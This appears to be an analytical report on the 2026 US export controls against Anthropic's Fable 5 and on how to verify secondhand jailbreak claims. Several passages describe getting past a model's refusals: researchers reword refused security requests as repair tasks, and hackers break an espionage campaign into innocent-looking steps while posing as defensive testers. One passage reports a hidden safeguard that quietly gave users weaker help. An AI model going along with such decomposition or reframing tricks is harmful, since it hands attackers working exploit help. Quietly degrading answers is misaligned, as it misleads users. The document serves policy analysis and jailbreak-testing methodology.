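The hardest legal question is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a prompt and gets an answer. Export rules apply to "technology" that a company releases, and BIS has traditionally taken release to mean handing over something like source code. A Fable 5 user never receives the model's code or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to cloud computing, which BIS has treated as a service outside the regulations. In a 2016 rule, BIS stated that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release.

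The essay suggests that the government might respond with an argument about distillation, which means training a copy of a model on its answers to a vast number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If distillation lets a user copy much of what makes a model valuable, access looks more like a release. The essay counters that software raises the same problem. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude finished programs.

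Another exception covers software that a company has already distributed widely, which could arguably include a model released to hundreds of millions of people. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, who thought the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", also told Herrera and Nolan that the order might conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

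Four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure in an 18 June letter to Lutnick, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Their 12 questions included whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. The members also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision.

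Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, because "is informed" letters follow a different process from licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). This answers the complaint about the usual sign-off by the State, Defense and Energy departments, but it is a weaker answer to the House members' question, which was about a separate requirement in the 2018 act.

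No court has decided any of these points. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that had lost access to the models, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The objections look strong, but they come mostly from critics, and the government never had to set out its full legal argument in response. Kessler evidently still thinks the power exists, and said at the hearing that AI companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

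### The administration's case

Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the most detailed public defence of the order in a post on X on Saturday 13 June. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. When Amodei refused, it issued the order "reluctantly", and it wanted to lift the order as soon as Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

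Sacks argued that this was inconsistent with Anthropic's reputation for always telling others to put safety first. He wrote that in this case the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026).

Anthropic's description of its models supports part of this argument. The company had kept earlier Mythos models from the public because of their hacking abilities, and it still says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. An official who heard that Fable 5's safeguards had failed could reasonably worry that the public now had access to Mythos. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached that level. The argument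 depends on whether the jailbreak gave access to abilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic denies that it did, citing tests with weaker models.

Officials were at least as angry about Anthropic's response as about the jailbreak. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's initial position was "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". Another said that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quoted a senior White House official describing the export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue.

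These complaints suggest that a more conciliatory reply on Friday might have prevented the order, even with the same technical evidence. They also make the order harder to defend as a judgement about danger, because the developer's tone had no effect on what the model could do.

The administration may also have been concerned about China. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had gained access. Nolan writes that the group had supposedly used the jailbreak that Amazon found, whereas Tom's Hardware says the suspected access was to Mythos. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when it discussed the Fable jailbreak with the company.

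### Anthropic's case

Anthropic published a statement on the night of the shutdown calling the order a misunderstanding. It described the bypass as narrow and said the technique had found a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic wrote that the government had "only given us verbal evidence", though the company had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

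Anthropic's broader objection was to the standard the government was applying. It argued that every model on the market can be jailbroken in some narrow way, so if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no leading developer could release a new one. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so under a law that sets out a fair, transparent process based on technical facts.

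The point about standards is persuasive, whatever one thinks of Amazon's finding. Before the release, UK AISI had made more progress against Fable 5's safeguards than Anthropic says Amazon did, yet the model went on sale and the US government did not object. But Anthropic had just spent months telling officials that this technology was unusually dangerous, then asked them to accept within hours, largely on its word, that a failure of the safeguards was harmless.

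On 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, Anthropic said that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had left this out. Anthropic still considered the finding a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

### Moussouris and the open letter

Anthropic privately sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that she was apparently the only outside expert to have read it. She considered the requests that worked defensive, because people who protect software constantly need to find flaws, fix them and check that the fixes work. She thought no one could remove that ability without making the model worse at defence, and called the order "misguided".

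Moussouris's relevant experience includes designing bug bounties and spending years in the US expert group that renegotiated the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement. In 2013, the agreement's members had added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered much ordinary defensive work, and the experts eventually won exemptions. Moussouris also sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees. Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying for this help (quoted in Willison, 2026). Still, Anthropic chose who would see the report, and an expert picked by the government or Amazon might have read it differently.

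One of Moussouris's predictions turned out partly wrong. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique, though it also interferes with harmless work, as Moussouris expected.

On Sunday 14 June, security specialists sent Lutnick and Cairncross an open letter called "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, organised the letter, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories by Monday, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe.

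The signatories asked the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they accepted that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but argued that the models "are not uniquely good". They wrote that AI models had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year, and that security workers used several of them daily. Fable 5 was one of the more frustrating models for this work, and its refusals of basic security tasks had become a joke in the field on the day it came out.

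Most of the signatories had not seen Amazon's report. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged this and took it as a sign of how strongly they felt. They were well placed to say what other models could do in June 2026, but without the report they could not judge whether Amazon's researchers had found something new. Their view that Mythos is not unique also contradicts Anthropic's claims, so the company could not adopt their whole argument without withdrawing some of what it had told customers.

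Political critics focused on the process. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who favours stronger oversight of AI, told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting leading models might sometimes be justified, but only under "a transparent, risk-based process with clear rules and consistent standards". He said the administration had repeatedly weakened other export controls while making "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic", and questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the same administration, wrote that it was impossible to tell whether the order targeted Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security.

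### The talks

Anthropic's staff met officials online every day after the first contact on Friday, and by Sunday senior technical staff had arrived in Washington. On Monday 15 June they met officials at the Commerce Department. Axios reported that they would also meet the CIA and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

By Tuesday, the meetings had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press reports suggested that officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which security experts say no developer knows how to build. By Thursday 18 June, Politico was reporting work on a deal that would restore both models and set up a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak is seriously dangerous. Anthropic had a realistic chance of meeting these terms, because the terms were based on the assumption that some jailbreaks would always occur.

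Meanwhile, customers had to manage without the models. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* describes developers whose automated work froze halfway through, and companies that hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Several European politicians took the shutdown as proof that their countries should stop depending on AI that Washington can switch off. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said other people can unplug infrastructure they control.

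### The return of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which first reported the letter, described these partners as more than 100 American companies and government agencies. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's.

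This order of events makes sense if the government's concern was who would be using the model, because it could check a list of 100 organisations but not the general public. Otherwise it looks odd, given that the fear in June was about people getting past Fable 5's safeguards to reach Mythos.

Under the letter, Lutnick could change the list at any time, and he reserved the right to revise the licence requirements "should circumstances change", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no details. Restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners and said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

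The next day, Axios reported that the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved Fable 5's return, although other agencies considered it safe. Axios credited Lutnick and Bessent with helping calm the dispute.

On Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick announced on X that the controls in the 12 June letter "are withdrawn" for both models. Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not clear which changes had persuaded officials. By then, Anthropic had trained the new classifier and promised the government earlier access to future models, and either could have been decisive.

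Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own website and developer platform on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. It said Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services would follow as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed expanding access.

Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, he contrasted the order with the same bureau's permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China.

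### What has become public since

Bloomberg published the 12 June letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review. Semafor and Axios have quoted substantial parts of the 26 June letter. Readers can therefore check what the government ordered and how it began to reverse the order.

Amazon does not appear to have published its report, so the public depends on descriptions by Anthropic, Moussouris and unnamed officials. The government has not published a technical assessment to support the letter either. When House members asked Kessler in July about Jassy's reported warning, Kessler would not confirm or deny it and said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Kessler pointed to CAISI as the body that carries out such work but did not say when the evaluation took place. The letter had gone out only a day after Jassy's calls.

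The rules for the next case are not public either. On 1 August, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but it did not disclose the contents or the companies taking part. On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on executive power, asked the Commerce Department for the framework's text and for records on its legal basis and on Gold Eagle in *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). The request does not list Amazon's report or any government evaluation of Fable 5, so even a full answer might leave the June decision unexplained.

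## Why is a secondhand account hard to verify?

Almost everyone who has judged Amazon's finding on Fable 5 has relied on somebody else's description because they did not have Amazon's report. A secondhand account is a description of a jailbreak by someone who neither found nor reproduced it. It may be accurate, but it usually lacks what another tester would need to check it: the prompts, the version of the model and its safeguards, the number of attempts, the work people did by hand, and how other models handle the same task.

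### From test scripts to a "cyber weapon"

The fullest public description of Amazon's tests comes from Katie Moussouris, the security specialist Anthropic sent the report to. In her post for Luta Security, she wrote that the researchers used open-source programs with published flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. They gave this code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. After Fable 5 refused to review it for security problems, they asked the models to repair it. Then, in several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that test the repairs. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Moussouris added that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

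Other people described the same work in more alarming terms. Alex Stamos, who organised the security experts' open letter, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the White House seemed worried about Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", a short program showing that someone can exploit a flaw. According to press reports summarised by GeekWire, Jassy told Bessent that the researchers had obtained information that could be used in cyberattacks. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that pose a national security threat. TechSpot quotes David Sacks as writing of "a jailbreak allowing operability of a cyber weapon". A Wall Street Journal reporter said in a PBS NewsHour interview by Sy and Hudgins that officials also feared users could get around safeguards against bioweapons. However, Moussouris, Stamos and Anthropic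 all describe Amazon's tests as work on software flaws.

These people did not simply pass the finding from one to the next, and some officials may have known things the others didn't. But someone who hears only "cyber weapon" can't tell that the flaws were already public or planted, or that humans did part of the work.

That human work matters a great deal for judging uplift, and the two best-informed accounts differ on how much of it was needed. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the test scripts "could be turned into proof of concept code in a multistage process", which suggests that people had to do the remaining steps. Anthropic wrote in its 30 June post that in one case the model itself produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Both accounts may be right, because a script that checks a repair often works by triggering the flaw and seeing whether the program still fails,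 so one reader may call it a patch test and another an exploit. Determining how much the model contributed would require the scripts and the full conversation record.

None of these descriptions gives the number of attempts. Anthropic reports how often its new classifier blocks the technique, but not how often the technique worked before.

Testing on known and planted flaws also limits what either side can conclude. Researchers use such flaws with good reason, because they can check the model's answers against a list. But success on known flaws doesn't show that the technique would find new ones in a large program. Stamos told Axios that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise. Similarly, Anthropic's finding that weaker models could spot the same flaws shows that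 this demonstration gave no uplift, but it is weaker evidence about what the technique could have done on harder code.

### Who had seen the report

Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. That may have been true at the time, but others soon spoke as if they knew its contents. Stamos said he had reviewed the underlying research and found "no unique capabilities that justify a reaction close to this", according to TechSpot, but Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) says only that he had spoken with the technical staffs involved. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, said the report showed Fable 5 finding bugs in at least four programs but was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", GeekWire reported. On 16 June, the Journal's reporter told PBS that "a lot of" experts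 who had seen the report considered the government's response excessive.

More copies may have been circulating than Moussouris knew. "Seen" and "reviewed" may also sometimes have meant that a person had read a summary or had the contents explained to them. Readers can't tell which, so they can't tell how many independent opinions they are getting.

| Who | Access to the finding | Reproduced it? | What they said publicly |
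|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers | Ran the tests | They were the finders | Nothing; Amazon won't discuss its advice to governments |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive | His own team's finding | No sign of it | Nothing beyond Amazon's statement |
| Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | Jassy's description | No sign of it | No technical details reported |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Amazon's findings, according to officials | Not disclosed | No published assessment |
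| CAISI | Fable 5's old and new safeguards | Not disclosed | No published assessment |
| White House | Amazon's findings and its agencies' advice | An unnamed official says the government ran its own tests | The jailbreak was very serious, but the details are classified |
| David Sacks, presidential adviser | Unclear | No sign of it | The jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable |
| Anthropic | A report and a demonstration | Repeated the tasks on other models and tested the technique on its new classifier | The finding was minor and involved routine defensive work |
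| Katie Moussouris | Read the report | No sign of it | The model was working as intended |
| Alex Stamos | Says he reviewed the research | No sign of it | Some findings were valid, but none showed a unique ability |
| Andrew Morris | Described the contents | No sign of it | The information was far from dangerous |
| Most signatories of the open letter | Other people's descriptions | No | Other leading models can do the same |

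The outside experts had almost no chance to repeat the tests, since Fable 5 was offline by the evening of 12 June. Their opinions can help readers judge whether the tasks Amazon chose were dangerous, but can't confirm that the model behaved as Amazon described. The most alarming statements came from officials who haven't said what they read or which tests they relied on.

### Accounts that conflict

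In its 12 June statement, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but also mentioned reviewing a report and a demonstration of the technique. These claims are consistent if the report came from Amazon, which had already told Anthropic about the finding, and officials only described the problem by phone. If so, Anthropic had to guess whether it was reading the document that had alarmed the government. A secondhand account can understate the government's case by omitting the report, or overstate how much Anthropic knew by omitting the complaint.

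Some accounts don't make clear whose report it was. In *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, an article in The Atlantic, Matteo Wong calls the document that Moussouris read "the White House's report". The software developer Simon Willison also quotes this passage. Moussouris calls the document a third-party research paper. A separate White House report would be a second source of evidence, but Wong's summary closely matches Moussouris's description of the paper, so they are almost certainly the same document.

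Reports also disagree about the timing of the 90-minute deadline. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government set it in a call at 1 p.m., hours before the formal order. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the start of the deadline at the order, at about 5:20 p.m. The earlier time is more likely because Herrera and Nolan also report that the deadline came before the export controls, and The Decoder was retelling other outlets' reporting.

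Retelling changed the claim about China more seriously. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on one person familiar with the matter. As updated on 13 June, it treated Amazon's jailbreak separately from a China-linked group's suspected access to Mythos. Nolan's summary joined the two, which implied the far graver claim that a foreign adversary had exploited the jailbreak.

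Later reporting made it easier to settle whether officials had intended a complete shutdown. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The official is unnamed, but the admission is consistent with the earlier requests for a takedown.

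### One word for different events

People used "jailbreak" for all of this, and often for other events too. Axios explained the word as "a technical flaw", which makes a jailbreak sound like a single fault that an engineer can find and remove. Moussouris rejected the word. The Decoder reported that she called Amazon's method "Defense Oriented Prompting" because defenders work this way every day. But she had also told the Washington Examiner that the researchers were trying to get past Fable 5's guardrails.

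These statements are easier to reconcile if the model's behaviour is considered separately from the danger of its answers. Fable 5 refused a request, then did closely related work when the researchers reworded it. That is a bypass in the ordinary sense, even if the work was harmless. Moussouris's objection is that the safeguards should have allowed the work in the first place. An official who heard only "they got past the guardrails" would have heard something true, but would not have learned the most important thing, which is whether the answers were dangerous.

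People also used the word "jailbreak" for several separate findings, including Amazon's, UK AISI's partial success, reports of jailbreaks by other companies, and an alleged bypass by the hobbyist Pliny. Anthropic disputed the alleged bypass, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users had got past the restriction on cyberattacks "within days", but he didn't say who did it or how. A reader who had just seen news of the export controls could easily take his post as confirmation of Amazon's finding.

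### Details that can't be published

People and companies that find jailbreaks, and the governments they report to, often have good reasons to withhold details. A working prompt can help criminals until the developer has blocked it. Amazon advises governments as a cloud provider, and they would probably ask for its advice less often if it disclosed what it told them. Intelligence agencies may need to protect what they know about an adversary.

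However, each of these reasons justifies keeping different things secret. The danger of misuse is a reason to withhold exact prompts, but much less of a reason to withhold how many attempts the researchers made or which other models they tested. This reason also weakens once a fix is in place.

A claim that details are classified is harder to assess. A White House spokesperson told The Atlantic that the jailbreak "was very serious" but that the specific details were classified. Amazon's paper was presumably not classified, since Anthropic could send it to a private consultant, so the secret details would have to be something else, such as the government's own tests or intelligence about who might use the technique. If so, the outside experts who dismissed the paper may not have seen the government's strongest evidence. But nobody outside the government can tell whether that evidence exists,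 and an official who had only the paper could give the same answer.

### What the NSA's review is worth

For example, after the NSA looked at Amazon's findings in June, officials felt they had "proof", Politico reported, and were unreceptive to Amodei's arguments, according to Bracy's summary in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A US official later told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. The official did not say who ran the tests, when they took place or what the results were.

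The public has only the NSA's conclusion, passed on by officials who were defending a decision they had already made. The agency has some of the best hackers in the world and could certainly have judged the finding properly, so if it concluded that the technique was dangerous, that deserves weight. But the public doesn't know whether the agency ran the prompts or read a paper, whether it compared Fable 5 with other models, or whether "proof" was the NSA's word or the officials'. Proof that the safeguards had failed in a way that exposed Mythos's unique abilities would be a strong reason to act, but proof that they could fail would be unremarkable, since Anthropic had said so at launch.

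According to press reports, the agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so it was not a neutral reviewer either. That is a reason to want to see the evidence behind its review, though it doesn't show that the review was biased.

A separate story about the NSA shows how quickly people can treat a striking quotation as evidence. Senator Mark Warner said on 11 June that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had described Mythos breaking into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. TechSpot reported that this had become the most cited explanation for the government's haste, though no agency had confirmed it. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who had reported the remark, wrote ten days after Warner spoke that the quotation was accurate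 but had lost crucial context as it spread. The remark was about a test of Mythos, so it had no bearing on whether Amazon's technique worked on Fable 5.

### What CAISI is said to have concluded

Anthropic's statement that CAISI praised Fable 5's safeguards is also a secondhand account. CAISI, a government body, has not published its results, and "extraordinarily strong" is Anthropic's paraphrase of CAISI's opinion.

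An unnamed official gave Axios a less flattering account, saying that Anthropic came to Washington to show it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate and required more. Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted a better block on this technique. Even so, Anthropic's post doesn't mention that CAISI had turned down an earlier attempt.

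SecurityBrief US attributed its account of CAISI's view to Anthropic, but within a few days other outlets had dropped the attribution. The Miami Herald stated as fact that CAISI had independently tested and approved the new safeguards. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* credited CAISI with confirming that the safeguards block Amazon's technique. Anthropic had not claimed that CAISI confirmed this. The figure of over 99% came from Anthropic's own measurement, and Anthropic reported CAISI's general praise separately.

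The Miami Herald quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". This confirms that the government was satisfied in the end, but doesn't show what it measured.

### The system changes, or disappears

Even someone who had Amazon's prompts could not easily check the June result today, because the new classifier is in place. If the prompts failed, that would show that the repair works, but not whether the original finding was correct.

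Developers can also change how a model behaves without users noticing. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that made it give less effective help with building leading AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic mentioned this in the system card, but after an outcry it apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, as Willison (2026) reported on 11 June. The safeguard had nothing to do with hacking, so it probably didn't affect Amazon's tests. But a tester in those first days could have mistaken a poor answer caused by the safeguard for the limit of the model's ability.

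The shutdown then ended all outside access to the model. According to TechSpot, UK AISI lost access to systems it was still evaluating. The institute was one of the few bodies with the skill to test Amazon's claim and no competing product to sell, and it had already worked on the same safeguards. The order therefore removed one of the best chances of an independent check while the government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts.

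Anthropic says that CAISI examined both versions of the safeguards, so it evidently kept or restored the old ones for testing. It could let an independent tester use the same set-up. If a developer archives the exact model, classifiers and standing instructions behind a disputed result, testers can check that result long after the public version has changed.

### Every witness has interests

Anthropic had a strong interest in the finding being seen as minor. It had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares, and Herrera and Nolan called the export controls an existential threat to the company. Administration officials had to defend an unprecedented order against a company they had been quarrelling with for months. Amazon had conflicting interests because it is both a competitor of Anthropic and a major investor in it.

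Anthropic chose Moussouris, whose past work on export controls made her view of the order fairly predictable. That doesn't undermine her description of what the researchers did, and nobody with access to the paper seems to have contradicted it publicly. Stamos works for the technology company Corridor, and many of the letter's signatories use these models at work, so they had practical reasons to want access back.

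Officials responded to Moussouris with political objections instead of technical ones. After the shutdown, they told Axios that Anthropic had added to the tension by enlisting an expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". This claim also became stronger as other outlets repeated it. Fortune (2026) took the remark to suggest that consulting Moussouris might have helped bring on the export controls, and Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* declared it the reason for the shutdown. According to Axios, she became involved after the models went offline, too late to have caused the order. Moussouris doesn't say in her post when Anthropic sent her the paper, so she may have been involved earlier, but the officials' remark doesn't support Techdirt's conclusion.

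Statements that go against a witness's interests are more informative. Anthropic's admission on 30 June that Fable 5 had produced exploit code is easy to believe because it made the company's first statement look incomplete. Anthropic also named eight models that it said could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. That claim suits Anthropic, but anyone with the report can test it because it names specific models that stayed available. The administration has not supported its view with anything as specific.

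### Anthropic's espionage report of November 2025

Seven months before the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic had itself asked the public to trust an account that outsiders couldn't check. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described hackers who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into a small number of these organisations. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

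According to Anthropic, the hackers jailbroke Claude by dividing the attack into tasks that looked innocent and pretending to work for a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, then banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations and the authorities.

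Anthropic published a stage-by-stage outline of the attack and explained how the hackers divided the work between people and Claude. It also disclosed that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery. But it did not name the victims or publish the prompts. It also left out "indicators of compromise", the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks.

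Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without supplying threat intelligence that others could verify. In Ars Technica, Dan Tentler of Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everybody else did. The day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic corrected its statement that Claude made thousands of requests per second to say that it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders could not have shown that the original figure was wrong, because they didn't have the records.

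Anthropic had those records, so it was in the best position to know what Claude did. The basic claim that an attack took place is credible, because it was embarrassing for the company to admit that spies had used its product. The 80 to 90% figure is much less credible, because it depends on how Anthropic counted the work, and a high number also advertised Claude's abilities and supported the company's warnings about AI. Keeping the victims and prompts secret is easy to defend, but security firms routinely publish indicators of compromise, so Anthropic needed a better explanation for leaving them out.

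Congress responded within two weeks. On 26 November, Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked Amodei to testify about the attack, and treated Anthropic's central claim as established. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing frontier risks, appeared at the hearing on 17 December. Lawmakers could question him, but that did not replace an outside examination of the logs.

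In June 2026, Anthropic promised to share its threat intelligence reports with officials early. Officials who receive them could ask for the underlying records and challenge figures such as the 80 to 90%, but the promise does not commit Anthropic to handing over those records or publishing more of the evidence.

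## What tests would confirm a reported jailbreak?

To confirm a reported jailbreak, testers have to obtain the behaviour again on the same model and safeguards. They then need to find out how often the technique works, how many kinds of request it unblocks, and whether the answers would help an attacker. The standing government process that CNAS proposes would cover much of this. A fuller procedure, which also draws on recent research into how jailbreak tests go wrong, has eight steps:

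1. Fix the system under test: the exact model, its classifiers, its standing instructions and its settings.
2. Run the finder's original prompts without changing them.
3. Repeat them enough times to estimate a success rate, and send the plain request, without the jailbreak, just as often.
4. Try the technique on new requests to measure its breadth.
5. Ask experts whether the answers are correct and useful.
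6. Give the same tasks to other models and tools.
7. Record all the work that people added.
8. After a fix, run the same tests on the old and the new safeguards.

Settings can change a test's result even when the model and safeguards stay the same. One setting, temperature, controls how randomly a model picks its words. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 under 49 different settings. Under most settings, about 20% of single attempts succeeded. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature, so a tester who doesn't know the finder's settings may get a very different result. With Fable 5, testers also need to check which model wrote each answer, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8.

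Good records make a reported jailbreak easier to confirm. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, keeps the datasets, configurations, run logs and automated grader versions from its jailbreak test for auditors, according to *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. Someone who finds a jailbreak could keep the same records and give them to whoever checks the claim.

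### How many attempts are enough?

If a reported technique works 10% of the time, a tester who tries it 20 times has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of seeing it fail every time, so 20 failures are only weak evidence against the report. The tester would need 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if the technique works 1% of the time.

Testers can also use a run of failures to set an upper limit on a jailbreak's success rate. If all *n* independent attempts fail, the upper limit *p* at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 20 failures the limit is about 14%, and after 300 it is about 1%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that even a 1% rate gives a persistent attacker about a 60% chance of success within 90 tries.

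A few successes also give only a rough estimate of a jailbreak's success rate. A tester who succeeds three times in 20 would estimate a rate of 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

All these figures assume independent attempts, but repeated attempts on the same request may not be a fair sample of what a technique can do. Suppose a technique always works on 5% of requests and never on the rest. A tester who tries ten requests 30 times each still has a 60% chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts. Trying 300 different requests once each would almost certainly reveal the jailbreak.

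Testers need to try the technique on new requests, and should choose those requests themselves, because people who report jailbreaks naturally submit the requests that worked. The share of new requests on which the technique succeeds measures how broadly it works.

Even 300 failures on varied requests are evidence only about the technique tested. Success rates differ between techniques, and a small change in wording may raise the rate. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's researchers deliberately held back some attacks, so FAR.AI's result of zero for Fable 5 is not evidence about those attacks.

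### Asking without the jailbreak

A model that refuses a plain request once may answer it on a later try, so testers need to know how much of a jailbreak's success comes from asking repeatedly. In one comparison, the best of 17 jailbreaks succeeded on 88% of requests to a version of Llama 2, with about 50 attempts per request. The researchers sent the plain requests only once each, and 31% succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once.

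The two teams used different graders, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Many of the requests were also barely harmful, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence of danger. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly did.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test without any jailbreak, sending each of 50 harmful requests 100 times to Llama 2 at an ordinary temperature. An automated grader with strict criteria still counted half of the requests as successes. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and had no separate classifiers in these tests, so the figures probably don't apply to Fable 5. The control is still worth running because it takes so little effort.

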